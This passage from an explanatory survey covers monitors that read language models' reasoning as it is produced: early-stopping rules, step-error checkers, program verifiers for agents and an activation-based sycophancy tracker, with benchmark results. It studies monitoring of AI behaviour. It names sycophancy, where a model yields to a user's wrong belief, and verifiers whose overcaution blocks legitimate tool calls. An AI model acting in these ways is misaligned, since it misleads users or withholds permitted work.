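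The rule does not need very precise tags. When the researchers simulated taggers of varying quality, results stayed close to those with GPT-4o-mini's labels as long as the F1 score was above 0.7. Below 0.4, the drop in R disappeared. Merging the 13 tags into as few as two broad groups also made little difference to the balance of tokens and accuracy. The choice of tags mattered more, since a ratio built from Context Repetition and the exploration of alternatives fell before the model reached its answer and so stopped it too soon.

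### Tokens saved and answers lost

Belkhiter and colleagues summarise their results as a 20–50% token saving with "comparable accuracy" on five standard benchmarks. The table gives the results at δ = 0.5, including on two harder sets of mathematics problems, BeyondAIME and IMO AnswerBench. "14B" is the DeepSeek model whose traces trained the tagger.

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy of full traces | Accuracy with TRACES |
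|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | GSM8K | 11% | 0.910 | 0.909 |
| 14B | MMLU-Pro | 25% | 0.652 | 0.664 |
| 14B | GPQA-Diamond | 25% | 0.603 | 0.583 |
| 14B | MATH500 | 22% | 0.923 | 0.865 |
| 14B | AIME | 28% | 0.483 | 0.383 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 34% | 0.954 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 27% | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3-8B | IMO AnswerBench | 36% | 0.328 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-8B | BeyondAIME | 34% | 0.380 | 0.120 |
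| GPT-OSS-120B | BeyondAIME | 20% | 0.420 | 0.340 |

(The 11% for GSM8K is the published figure. The average token counts beside it, 663 and 553, imply a saving of 17%.)

"Comparable" is a fair description for school word problems and the two benchmarks that range beyond mathematics, but it is much harder to defend for competition mathematics. On MATH500, a saving of about a fifth lowers the 14B model's accuracy from 92.3% to 86.5%, and a saving of 49% lowers it to 73.5%. On AIME, the same model solves 23 of the 60 test problems instead of 29. Qwen3-8B loses more than two-thirds of its correct answers on BeyondAIME.

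Early stopping also seems to make success on a given problem vary more from run to run, which average accuracy doesn't show. The researchers ran the 14B model on MATH500 five times. With full traces, it solved 83.6% of the problems in all five runs, but with TRACES at δ = 0.5 that share fell to 69.6%. The share it solved at least once barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.4%.

A lower threshold reduces the loss of accuracy but also saves fewer tokens. On BeyondAIME, δ = 0.2 lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy by three percentage points and its token use by 5%. Belkhiter and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 for such problems and acknowledge that the trade-off gets worse as tasks get harder. An operator who receives a mix of easy and hard questions would have to choose a threshold without knowing which kind comes next.

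### Asking for brevity, setting a limit and reading confidence

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to be brief. Belkhiter and colleagues used several prompts to tell the models not to be verbose or check too much. The table compares the version placed in the user's message, without examples, with the TRACES setting that saved the closest share of tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy of full traces | Request for brevity: saved, accuracy | TRACES: saved, accuracy |
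|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 0.954 | 35%, 0.955 | 34%, 0.878 |
| 14B, MATH500 | 0.923 | 21%, 0.933 | 22%, 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 0.882 | 42%, 0.890 | 41%, 0.858 |
| Qwen3-8B, BeyondAIME | 0.380 | 37%, 0.300 | 34%, 0.120 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.545 | 64%, 0.510 | 62%, 0.399 |
| 8B DeepSeek, GSM8K | 0.829 | 45%, 0.771 | 43%, 0.792 |
| 14B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.603 | 32%, 0.577 | 35%, 0.603 |

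Asking the model to be brief does better than TRACES in the first five rows and worse in the last two. On MATH500, three models became slightly more accurate when asked to be brief, while TRACES at the same savings lowered their accuracy by two to eight points. A likely reason is that a model writing concisely still finishes its argument, whereas TRACES may stop it halfway.

Asking a model to be brief can sharply reduce its accuracy, however. When the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, a 30B Qwen3 model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 0.707 to 0.348, and adding an example reduced it to 0.232. A stopping rule works even on a model that ignores the instruction. Still, an operator who wants shorter traces has good reason to try a one-line request before building a tagger.

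Belkhiter and colleagues also compared TRACES with another simple method, a fixed token limit. They measured the average length of a model's traces on each benchmark and set limits from a quarter of that average to four times as much. TRACES performed about as well as these limits at equal token counts, and where a limit did better, its advantage was at most two to four percentage points. This weakens the case for analysing the content of every step, since a token limit doesn't use that content at all. The researchers argue that the limit requires advance measurements for each model and benchmark, while TRACES does not. But the best δ also depends on how hard the questions are, so TRACES needs some calibration too.

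Results from the companion method support using tags more strongly. Belkhiter and colleagues counted only one kind of step and stopped the model when the count passed a limit. With the same number of tokens, limiting Verification or Self-Talk steps gave higher accuracy than limiting total steps in almost every setting. In one MATH500 test, a limit of five verifications kept 85% of the original accuracy with half the tokens. But this comparison used training questions and GPT-4o-mini's labels, and the curves for AIME and GPQA were noisier.

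White-box methods can also use information that isn't in the text, such as token probabilities. DEER forces a trial answer at points where the model changes direction and stops if the token probabilities show enough confidence in that answer. Belkhiter and colleagues compared it with TRACES on two models and three benchmarks, and each method did better in three of the six cases. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, DEER saved 63% of the tokens with an accuracy of 0.854, while TRACES saved only 41% at about the same accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, both methods saved 47% for that model, but TRACES was more accurate, at 0.469 against 0.424. Both accuracies are well below the 0.545 that the model reached with full traces.

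### Whether continued reasoning does harm

Early stopping has so far seemed to save tokens but lower accuracy. It could raise accuracy if models often reached a correct answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish *verbose* overthinking, which wastes tokens but keeps the correct answer, from *harmful* overthinking, which ends in a wrong one. They cut each trace at every line break and made the model answer from each prefix. Most of their experiments involve models that also read images, but they tested two models on text-only benchmarks.

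| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy of full traces | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct answer | Average steps, full and stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 and 29 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 and 30 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 and 31 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 and 145 |

On these figures, perfect stopping would add 20 to 33 percentage points. But the calculation uses the answer key to pick the stopping point, and it counts a question as solved if any forced answer is correct, even if the next one is wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that switches between them over 126 steps will probably give the right one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common in multiple-choice questions. In their experiments with images, harmful overthinking was more common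 when the model had to write its own answer (24% of solved samples) than when it chose from options (11%). AIME answers are also hard to guess. Even so, the table gives an upper limit, and a monitor without the answer key is unlikely to come near it.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, put the question in a form that a monitor's builder can use. For a given prefix, let π be the probability that an answer forced now is correct, and Φ the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. The average gain from a stopping rule is

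E[π − Φ]

taken over the points where the rule stops. Stopping improves accuracy only where π is greater than Φ. A forecast of the final outcome estimates Φ alone, so it can't settle the question, however accurate it is. For example, two traces may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. The first should stop and the second should continue. The ratio R measures neither probability directly. It relies on a statistical link between checking and having an answer.

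Zhou and colleagues measured the difference by forcing an answer every 512 tokens in a 1.5B DeepSeek model's MATH-500 traces. They found 379 traces with a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens and took the earliest such point in each, regardless of how the trace ended. They then had the model continue four times from each point. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

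The gap between 3.6 points and 20 to 33 points is large, but the two studies measured different things. Caldarella and colleagues looked for a correct answer at every line break, which gives many more chances to find one when a model keeps changing its answer. Zhou and colleagues found that checking more often raised the number of traces that lost an early correct answer, but only from five to seven in a sample of 240. Their problems were also easier than GPQA and AIME, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters. On harder problems from OlympiadBench, the share of traces that lost an early correct answer was still only 3.8%. Zhou and colleagues' estimate is more useful for building a monitor because it compares stopping with continuing from the same point.

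They also explain why longer reasoning can look harmful when it isn't. Among traces still running, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that continued improved by 8.5 points, but easier problems, which the model mostly got right, finished and left the group, lowering the average by 16.8 points.

This leaves little accuracy for a stopping rule to gain. Using the correct answers to stop each trace at its best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the 1.5B model (two of 110 traces) and 2.5 points for a 7B model (two of 80). None of the practical rules that Zhou and colleagues replayed both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

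Practical rules for stopping early often lower accuracy substantially. One text-only rule stops the model when consecutive forced answers agree. In the replay, this cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, found a similar loss with the 7B model on OlympiadBench, where accuracy was 56.4% with full traces but 46.0% when the model was stopped at the first repeated answer. They propose letting the model continue after its answers agree while suppressing words such as "Wait", which requires control over its token probabilities. Caldarella and colleagues tested agreement rules on the models that read images. Waiting for five identical answers in a row shortened the traces by about half but raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%, possibly because it cut off later recoveries.

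Zhou and colleagues showed in an experiment how a forced answer can mislead. They took 90 points where the model had a correct answer and inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. Only 32.2% of the answers forced immediately afterwards were correct. When the model continued reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, almost the same as without the false correction. A monitor that stopped the model right after the false correction would have lost most of the correct answers it reached by continuing.

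### Sampling continuations from a partial trace

A monitor can avoid forced answers by letting the model finish from a partial trace several times. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, call their version Black-box Adaptive Early Exit. It uses no tags and works as follows:

1. Take the first 10% of the trace and have the model continue from it eight times, independently.
2. If enough of the continuations agree, for example six of the eight, stop the original trace and return the majority answer.
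3. Otherwise, let the original trace continue and repeat the test at 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.
4. If no test succeeds, return the answer of the full trace.

Most problems pass the first test, so the median problem requires nine calls to the model, one for the original trace and eight for the continuations. The maximum is 73 calls. On MATH-500, four configurations of Qwen3 avoided 68–73% of the original trace's tokens with no change in accuracy. A version that ran all nine tests on every problem avoided 70–78% and raised accuracy by one to five points.

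These savings don't count the tokens used by the continuations. Wang and Zhu estimate that the method uses 3.6 to 5 times as many tokens as a single MATH-500 trace, and they advise against it where tokens are scarce. Even this estimate may be too low. In a sample of 100 problems, continuations from the 10% point averaged 2,276 tokens, while the original traces had an average of 2,163 tokens left. Eight such continuations would use almost eight times as many tokens as the original trace. Running them in parallel would not save time, because each takes about as long as finishing the original.

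The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation because the method in the published tests stopped when enough continuations were *correct*, which requires the answer key. With a threshold of six out of eight, the majority answer was always correct when the method stopped, so stopping early could not lower accuracy. A live monitor can measure only agreement, and continuations can agree on a wrong answer. In a separate check by Wang and Zhu, at least six of eight continuations agreed at the 10% point for two of 17 MATH-500 problems that the model got wrong, and for four of ten such problems on GPQA. The tests also place each checkpoint at a percentage of the finished trace's length, which isn't available during live monitoring, so a live monitor would have to use fixed intervals.

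The study is more useful as a warning about answer forcing. When the 32B Qwen3 model was 10% of the way through its trace, at least six of eight continuations were correct on 70% of problems, but forced answers were correct on only 34%. Wang and Zhu call this difference the *detection–extraction gap*. On the problem 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, for example, all eight continuations reached the correct sum, −50, while the forced answer was 50. The gap narrows as the trace grows and has almost closed by 70% of the way through. TRACES forces an answer whenever it stops, so it is most at risk from this gap when a high threshold makes it stop early.

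Wang and Zhu conclude that the model "knows" the answer before it can state it, and that the forcing phrase disturbs its normal output. For a prefix of length k, they write

P_free(a*) − P_forced(a*) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced)

Here a* is the correct answer, the two P's are the answer distributions under free and forced continuation, and d_TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. The inequality follows from this definition whatever caused the gap, so it doesn't support one explanation over another.

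The wording of the phrase matters, and five different phrases produced gaps of 39 to 94 points. But much of the gap probably has a simpler explanation: the model has not yet worked out the answer at 10% of the trace and does so during the continuation. The length of the continuations fits this explanation, as does a control in which the 32B model started each problem from scratch eight times and took a majority vote. The control solved 87.6% of the solvable MATH-500 problems, while continuations from the 10% point were correct 89.0% of the time on average. The partial trace added very little, so the model's success shows mainly that it could solve the problem.

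### What the tags show about wrong traces

A sequence of tags might also reveal that a run is failing. Belkhiter and colleagues labelled three models' traces on 1,000 MATH500 training problems and compared those that ended correctly with those that did not, using three measures:

- *Loops* count how often the model goes from evaluative steps back to constructive ones and then to evaluative ones again. The sequence C E C E E C E contains two loops.
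- *Stagnation* is the longest run of consecutive steps with the same tag, using all 13 tags.
- *Entropy* measures the variety of tags. It uses the same formula as token entropy, with the share of steps that have each tag in place of the token probabilities.

| Model | Wrong traces | Loops: correct, wrong | Stagnation: correct, wrong | Entropy in the first half: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
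| 8B DeepSeek | 105 | 4.83, 9.34 | 5.51, 6.67 | 1.61, 1.82 |
| 14B DeepSeek | 59 | 4.67, 13.81 | 5.36, 6.53 | 1.59, 1.86 |
| QwQ-32B | 33 | 6.40, 15.88 | 5.89, 7.00 | 1.77, 1.99 |

All three measures are higher for wrong traces in every model, and loops show by far the largest difference. For the 14B model, wrong traces average about three times as many loops as correct ones. But individual traces vary widely. The standard deviation is 13.5 loops for wrong traces and 5.5 for correct ones, so many wrong traces loop no more than a typical correct one.

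Trace length could explain much of this difference, because longer traces have more room for loops. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains of reasoning than correct ones. Length also affects stagnation, since the longest run tends to grow with the number of steps. Entropy is less sensitive to length, but very short traces score low because they have little room for variety.

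Difficulty is another possible cause. The hardest of the five levels accounts for 62 of the 8B model's 105 wrong traces (59%) but only 232 of its 895 correct traces (26%), so comparing loops in wrong and correct traces partly compares hard problems with easier ones. Within the hardest level, wrong traces do not contain more checking, averaging 23 evaluative steps to the correct traces' 24. A higher loop count might still reflect a real difference in how the model alternates between building and checking, but Belkhiter and colleagues do not give loop counts by level or per 100 steps. Without those figures, loop counts may indicate little more to a monitor than that the problem is hard and the trace is long.

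The same data show a problem with the TRACES stopping rule. On the hardest problems, the 8B model's wrong traces average 139 constructive steps and 23 evaluative ones, which gives an R of about 0.86. The averages at the other four levels give values between 0.63 and 0.84. A typical wrong trace would therefore end with R still above a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6. TRACES is most likely to stop a model that has begun to check an answer, and it may not stop one that keeps rebuilding a failed argument, even though stopping that run would lose no correct answer.

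## Checking each step for errors as it appears

TRACES can detect that a model has begun to check its work, but not whether the check is right. Researchers have built monitors to judge whether steps are sound, using process reward models (trained to score each step), general language models with written instructions, and ordinary programs that test steps against fixed rules.

### What counts as an error

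One mistake affects everything that follows from it. If a model writes 6 × 12 = 62 and then correctly subtracts 50, it is unclear whether the subtraction is wrong too. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and the prefix that ends at step t gets the label

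yₜ = 1 if any of s₁, …, sₜ is erroneous, and yₜ = 0 otherwise

The label can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the monitor's job is to find the step at which it changes.

This definition is awkward for reasoning models because the label stays at 1 even after the model fully corrects its mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels each later step separately, as incorrect if it builds on the mistake and correct if it fixes the mistake or begins a sound new approach. Most of the tests below still require finding only the first error.

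### Process reward models

A process reward model reads a solution with a marker after each step and produces a score at every marker. It reads from left to right, so each score depends only on the text up to that marker. As *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out, this matches live use.

A monitor also needs a rule for turning scores into verdicts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and accepts the solution if no step does. It applies this rule to ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must identify the first faulty step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by flagging every solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had the most step-by-step training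 labels, scored best overall in this comparison. A model trained on labels guessed automatically did very badly, which suggests that good checkers of this type need expensive annotation.

The scores sometimes predict whether the final answer will be correct, rather than measure whether the step itself is correct. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, the target is Φ from the previous section, which is a prediction of this kind. An error that the model will probably fix barely lowers Φ, and a correct step in a hopeless approach may score poorly. *SmartSwitch* (2025) explicitly uses process reward models to estimate how promising each line of thought in a trace is. Taking the last score in a line of thought worked better than the other ways it tested of combining the scores.

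Process reward models have performed poorly on long traces. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 traces from early reasoning models, averaging 4,418 tokens, and divided each into about 16 sections. People with graduate degrees marked the faulty sections. The best process reward model, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, found them with an F1 of 29.2%. The 72B version scored 26.4%.

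Setting a cut-off was part of the difficulty. He and colleagues doubted that thresholds from short solutions would carry over, so they flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. The 7B model's ranking was more useful than this result suggests, since the section it scored lowest was faulty in 49% of traces. But a live monitor can't identify the lowest-scoring section until the trace is finished, because a later section may score lower.

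The same study prompted general language models to list the faulty sections, and the best, GPT-4-turbo, reached 40.8%. These models did worse as traces got longer, while the process reward models, which scored one section at a time, were less affected by length. DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at criticising its own traces than those of other models, which is an argument for using a separate monitor.

All of these models are now old, but newer ones also do worse on longer records. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested newer models on records of AI agents using tools. Their accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the records, while their accuracy at judging individual steps fell less.

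### The Reasoning Safety Monitor

Wang and colleagues built their monitor by writing instructions for an ordinary language model, without any further training. They call a chain of reasoning safe if it has three properties:

- *Task fidelity*: the model has understood the question and its conditions.
- *Inferential validity*: each step follows from the question and the earlier steps.
- *Process integrity*: the reasoning moves towards an answer without looping, drifting or skipping necessary work.

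They then divide violations into six types and illustrate each with the same problem. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The correct answer is 72.

| Error type | Property violated | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Task fidelity | Reads "half as many" as twice as many, and gets 48 + 96 = 144 |
| Logical fallacy | Inferential validity | Argues that because May's sales halved, the total halves too, and answers 24 |
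| Calculation error | Inferential validity | Adds 48 and 24 to get 62 |
| Reasoning loop | Process integrity | Halves 48 and doubles 24 again and again |
| Goal deviation | Process integrity | Works out May's sales, then turns to the history of the paper clip |
| Premature conclusion | Process integrity | Answers 96 with no working at all |

Three doctoral students used these types to annotate 2,429 chains of reasoning, recording the first faulty step and its type. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for the step's position and 0.86 for its type. The students agreed much more closely than the language models did on the ReasonType tags, although those tags had 13 categories. The students could also choose "other" but never did.

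Whenever the reasoning model completes a step, the monitor receives the original problem, any background material and every step so far. The input grows throughout the trace because earlier steps are never dropped, although Wang and colleagues call it a sliding window. The monitor needs the full history to detect when the model has drifted from its goal or contradicted something it wrote much earlier.

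The monitor returns a structured verdict with five fields. For the calculation error above, it might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Error detected | True |
| Error type | Calculation error |
| Confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.98 |
| Location, as an exact quotation | "48 + 24 = 62" |
| Explanation, in at most 50 words | The sum is 72, not 62. |

A program can act on the first field, and a person can look up the quotation and decide whether the objection is fair. Only the first field triggers the interrupt, regardless of the confidence score.

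Two of the instructions are meant to prevent false alarms. The monitor must judge only the current step, so that it doesn't report an old error again. It must also count only definite false conclusions as errors and accept guesses, hypotheses and questions such as "Maybe X is true", because a model exploring a problem has to be able to propose ideas that turn out to be wrong.

The second rule still lets the monitor stop a run over a definite error that the model is about to correct. In the earlier baker example, a monitor following these instructions would stop the run at "22 + 50 = 62", one step before the model fixed the sum.

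### How well it finds the first error

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 faulty chains, 100 from each of six collections. Two collections contain natural mistakes, and the other four contain reasoning corrupted by attacks. With Gemini-3-Flash as the underlying model, the monitor identified the first faulty step in 92.0% of chains, compared with 74.3% for Qwen2.5-PRM, the 7B process reward model from the earlier study. The table also includes LCM, which uses GPT-4o to check for factual errors.

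| Error type | Reasoning Safety Monitor | Qwen2.5-PRM | LCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 92% | 78% | 67% |
| Logical fallacy | 77% | 58% | 3% |
| Calculation error | 95% | 84% | 31% |
| Reasoning loop | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| Goal deviation | 97% | 88% | 38% |
| Premature conclusion | 94% | 46% | 84% |
| Overall | 92.0% | 74.3% | 53.5% |

Logical fallacies are the hardest type for the monitor, at 77%. They can be consistent with the surrounding text, so the monitor has to assess the argument itself. The process reward model is weakest on premature conclusions, probably because it scores the steps that are written, and the fault is a missing step.

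The overall figure is the unweighted average of the six rows. In the two collections of natural mistakes, logical fallacies and calculation errors are the most common types, while the three process errors are rare. For an operator worried about natural mistakes, the 77% and the 95% are therefore more relevant than the 92%. Much of the test set also comes from ordinary chat models, whose solutions contain less backtracking than a long reasoning trace.

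Scores depend heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-PRM scores 74.3% here but 29.2% on the long traces of He and colleagues, where it had to find every faulty section instead of the first faulty step. Comparing the monitor's 92.0% with GPT-4-turbo's earlier 40.8% therefore doesn't show that prompted models have more than doubled their accuracy.

The monitor named the correct error type in 87.3% of chains. It can get credit for the type even if it picks the wrong step. For example, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the underlying model, type accuracy is slightly higher than position accuracy.

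| Underlying model | First faulty step | Error type | First faulty step, without the list of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.0% | 87.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.3% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 83.2% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.0% | 66.7% | 54.8% |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues removed the six types from the instructions and asked the model only to look for errors. They conclude that the list of types is critical, but it adds 33 points for Gemini and only 1.5 for Qwen, so its value depends heavily on the model. Part of the gain may come from telling the model what the test counts as an error. A model could reasonably classify a correct but repetitive check as error-free unless its instructions define it as an error. The Qwen result is encouraging for operators who want to run everything on their own machines, because Qwen's weights are open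 and it scores within two points of the best model.

A monitor that finds errors well could still disrupt the model's ordinary work by stopping it too often. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on two standard benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | No monitor | Reasoning Safety Monitor | Qwen2.5-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 91.6% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 82.3% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
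| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GSM8K | 76.2% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MMLU | 85.0% | 82.3% | 66.7% |

The monitor changes accuracy by less than three points in either direction. The process reward model lowers accuracy by 10 and 18 points on MMLU, which covers many subjects outside the mathematics that the model was built for. But GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and seldom writes a false start and then repairs it, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many correct answers the monitor would cut off in long traces. The next section covers a further problem, false alarms on sound traces.

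### Checking with programs

A program can check some reasoning steps conclusively, while a language model can only estimate whether they are correct. For example, if a step includes a move two squares north through a maze, code can check that move against the map. But the move must first be extracted from a rambling trace in a form that code can use, which is difficult.

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, solve this by asking the reasoning model itself. Their system works as follows:

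1. It polls the trace at regular intervals. For puzzles and coding tasks, it does so after every 40 blank lines.
2. It forks the generation. The original run continues, while a copy receives the same prefix and a request to list the current state, such as the moves made so far.
3. It passes the state to the verifiers, which run alongside the original trace. Each returns true, false or unknown. Unknown means that the trace doesn't yet contain enough information, and the model carries on.
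4. If a verifier returns false, the system discards everything written since the fork, adds a message explaining the violation, and lets the model continue from there.
5. After five such corrections, it gives up and outputs "No solution".

At the step lengths that Belkhiter and colleagues measured, 40 blank lines correspond to roughly 1,100 to 1,800 tokens, so the system checks far less often than the Reasoning Safety Monitor. It needs control over generation but not access to the model's weights or activations. For agents that use tools, it can read the tool calls directly without a fork, which also lets it work with closed models. It holds back any call that would change a database until the verifiers approve it.

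Mistakes in extracting the state were rare. Of about 12,000 maze states, five were wrong and 15 were missing. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls.

The table shows the main results. All of them use a 30B Qwen3 reasoning model except the VitaBench results, which use Claude Haiku 4.5. An asterisk means the system could restart once if the final answer failed its checks.

| Benchmark | Task | Normal run | With interwhen | Tokens used, relative to normal |
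|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze* | Following a path | 88.5% | 97.9% | 133% |
| SpatialMap* | Relative positions | 74.7% | 85.3% | 154% |
| Game of 24 | Arithmetic puzzle | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | Logic grid | 79.2% | 90.6% | 103% |
| Verina* | Writing code | 56.1% | 73.5% | 174% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Customer service, one agent | 32.2% | 87.7% | 97% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Customer service | 34.2% | 44.7% | Not given |
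| AgentSafetyBench | Safe use of tools | 48.8% | 72.3% | 132% |
| VitaBench | Multi-step services | 17.0% | 23.0% | Not given |

Checking during the reasoning can do better than checking only the answer. With the same verifiers and up to four attempts, checking only the finished answer gave 88.8% on Maze and 64.0% on Verina, while also checking along the way gave 97.9% and 76.5%. On Maze, the answer-only version used no more tokens than a normal run, so its check apparently never rejected an answer. Maze questions are multiple choice, so the verifier has very little to test in an answer that is a single letter.

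Bhat and colleagues also tested the effect of the feedback messages by replaying saved Maze traces up to each message. They compared the probability of the correct option, if the model had to answer immediately, with and without the message. The first message raised this probability from 0.40 to 0.88. Later messages helped less, because the model already favoured the correct option in most of the traces that received them.

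On the telecom tasks, verifiers that a language model wrote from the company's policy document raised the score from 32.2% to 42.1%. The researchers then examined some runs and added rules that the document had left out. For example, the task required a top-up of exactly 2 GB of data, while the policy specified at most 2 GB. These rules raised the score to 71.1%. A further check, which infers from the customer's request which tool calls the agent should make, raised it to 87.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from knowledge that was not in the policy. If the runs came from the same 114 tasks as the test, the verifiers are also partly fitted to the test.

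### Where no program can check

These verifiers work only when someone can state the rule precisely. Bhat and colleagues mention instructions such as "prioritize customer satisfaction", which no program can test reliably. AgentSafetyBench warns agents against using tools before they have the necessary information, but does not define which information is necessary. The verifiers written for it were cautious and sometimes blocked legitimate calls, which made the agent less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

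Formal proof has the same limit. Bhat and colleagues had a language model write telecom verifiers in Lean, with proofs that they match a formal specification. The system scored 83.8% with these verifiers. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the written policy, and the proof doesn't cover rules that the policy leaves out.

Much ordinary reasoning isn't covered by a written policy. A program can check a sum or a refund, but not whether a model has fairly weighed two readings of a contract. For such steps, an operator has to rely on a language model's judgement or, if one exists, a process reward model from the same field.

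### Tracking sycophancy

Some faults are hard to express as a rule because they concern the reason for a step. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. A sycophantic trace may contain a sentence such as "The user says C, so I will go with C," or it may become more favourable to C without giving a reason.

*MONICA* (Hu, Yang et al., 2025) tracks this tendency while the model is reasoning. Its monitor uses punctuation to time its checks, but the checks rely on the model's activations, so the method is not text-only and requires access to the model's internals.

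At each check, the monitor averages the activations of the most recent tokens at a chosen layer to get a vector h, then computes a sycophancy drift score:

SDS = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on 2,000 sycophantic and 2,000 non-sycophantic examples. The score lies between 0 and 1. If it exceeds a threshold, MONICA pushes the activations away from the sycophantic pattern. The push gets stronger as the average score across the monitored layers rises. The model keeps writing during this process, without an interruption or a message.

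Hu and colleagues tested MONICA on three small reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. With MONICA, Qwen3-4B answered 55.8% of AIME problems correctly, compared with 37.9% with the best of four other methods. The improvement was much smaller for most other combinations of model and benchmark. MONICA did not always reduce sycophancy. On GPQA with one type of hint, averaged over the three models, it had the highest accuracy of the five methods but also the highest share of answers that matched the wrong hint (51.6%).

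The researchers found that sycophantic passages were hard to detect in the activations for a whole trace but much clearer in short segments, which is relevant to text-only monitors as well. They used a language model that read only the text to find training examples, so some sycophancy must be visible in the words. They did not test how much a text-only monitor would miss.

### Halt, wait or give feedback

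MONICA steers the model, interwhen corrects it, and the Reasoning Safety Monitor stops it. The best response depends largely on what the model would have done next.

Models often recover from errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into several models' reasoning and found some self-correction in all of them, although every model except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. After an error in a competition problem, Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected itself in 81.9% of cases. In another 10.8%, it gave the correct answer without mentioning the error.

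This silent recovery was even more common in models derived from DeepSeek-R1. On school word problems, they gave the correct answer in 55–78% of cases while leaving the inserted error in the trace, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. A monitor that halted at the first error would have lost all of these answers, and waiting for a visible correction would have saved few of them. An inserted error may be easier to overcome than one the model produced itself, so the figures probably overstate recovery in normal use.

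Other evidence seems to favour stepping in early, but it comes only from failed runs. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 484 wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. In 89% of them, the model had made an early wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption, and never revised it despite later checks. These uncorrected mistakes were usually the cause of failure, but models may still recover from early mistakes frequently, because the sample excludes traces in which the model corrected its mistake and answered correctly.

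Chen and colleagues also compared restart points for a 20B model's failed traces. When they cut the traces just before the wrong commitment, 17.5% of new attempts succeeded, compared with 6.7% when they kept the mistake and restarted from one of the model's later attempts to check its work. This matters for interwhen, which discards the text written after the fork but keeps the faulty step in the prefix. Unlike a plain restart, though, interwhen adds a message telling the model what is wrong.

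Even precise feedback may not be enough for a weaker model. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that four small models without special reasoning training solved fewer than 40% of problems even when given the location of the error. The models did respond when an outside program inserted expressions of uncertainty into their reasoning. The study therefore recommends having an external monitor detect errors and the model try to fix them.

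Bhat and colleagues work out when feedback helps. They treat each trace as switching between a sound state and a faulty one. At each step, a sound trace goes wrong with probability δ, and a faulty trace recovers by itself with probability γ. Without a monitor, the long-run probability of being in the sound state is

γ / (γ + δ)

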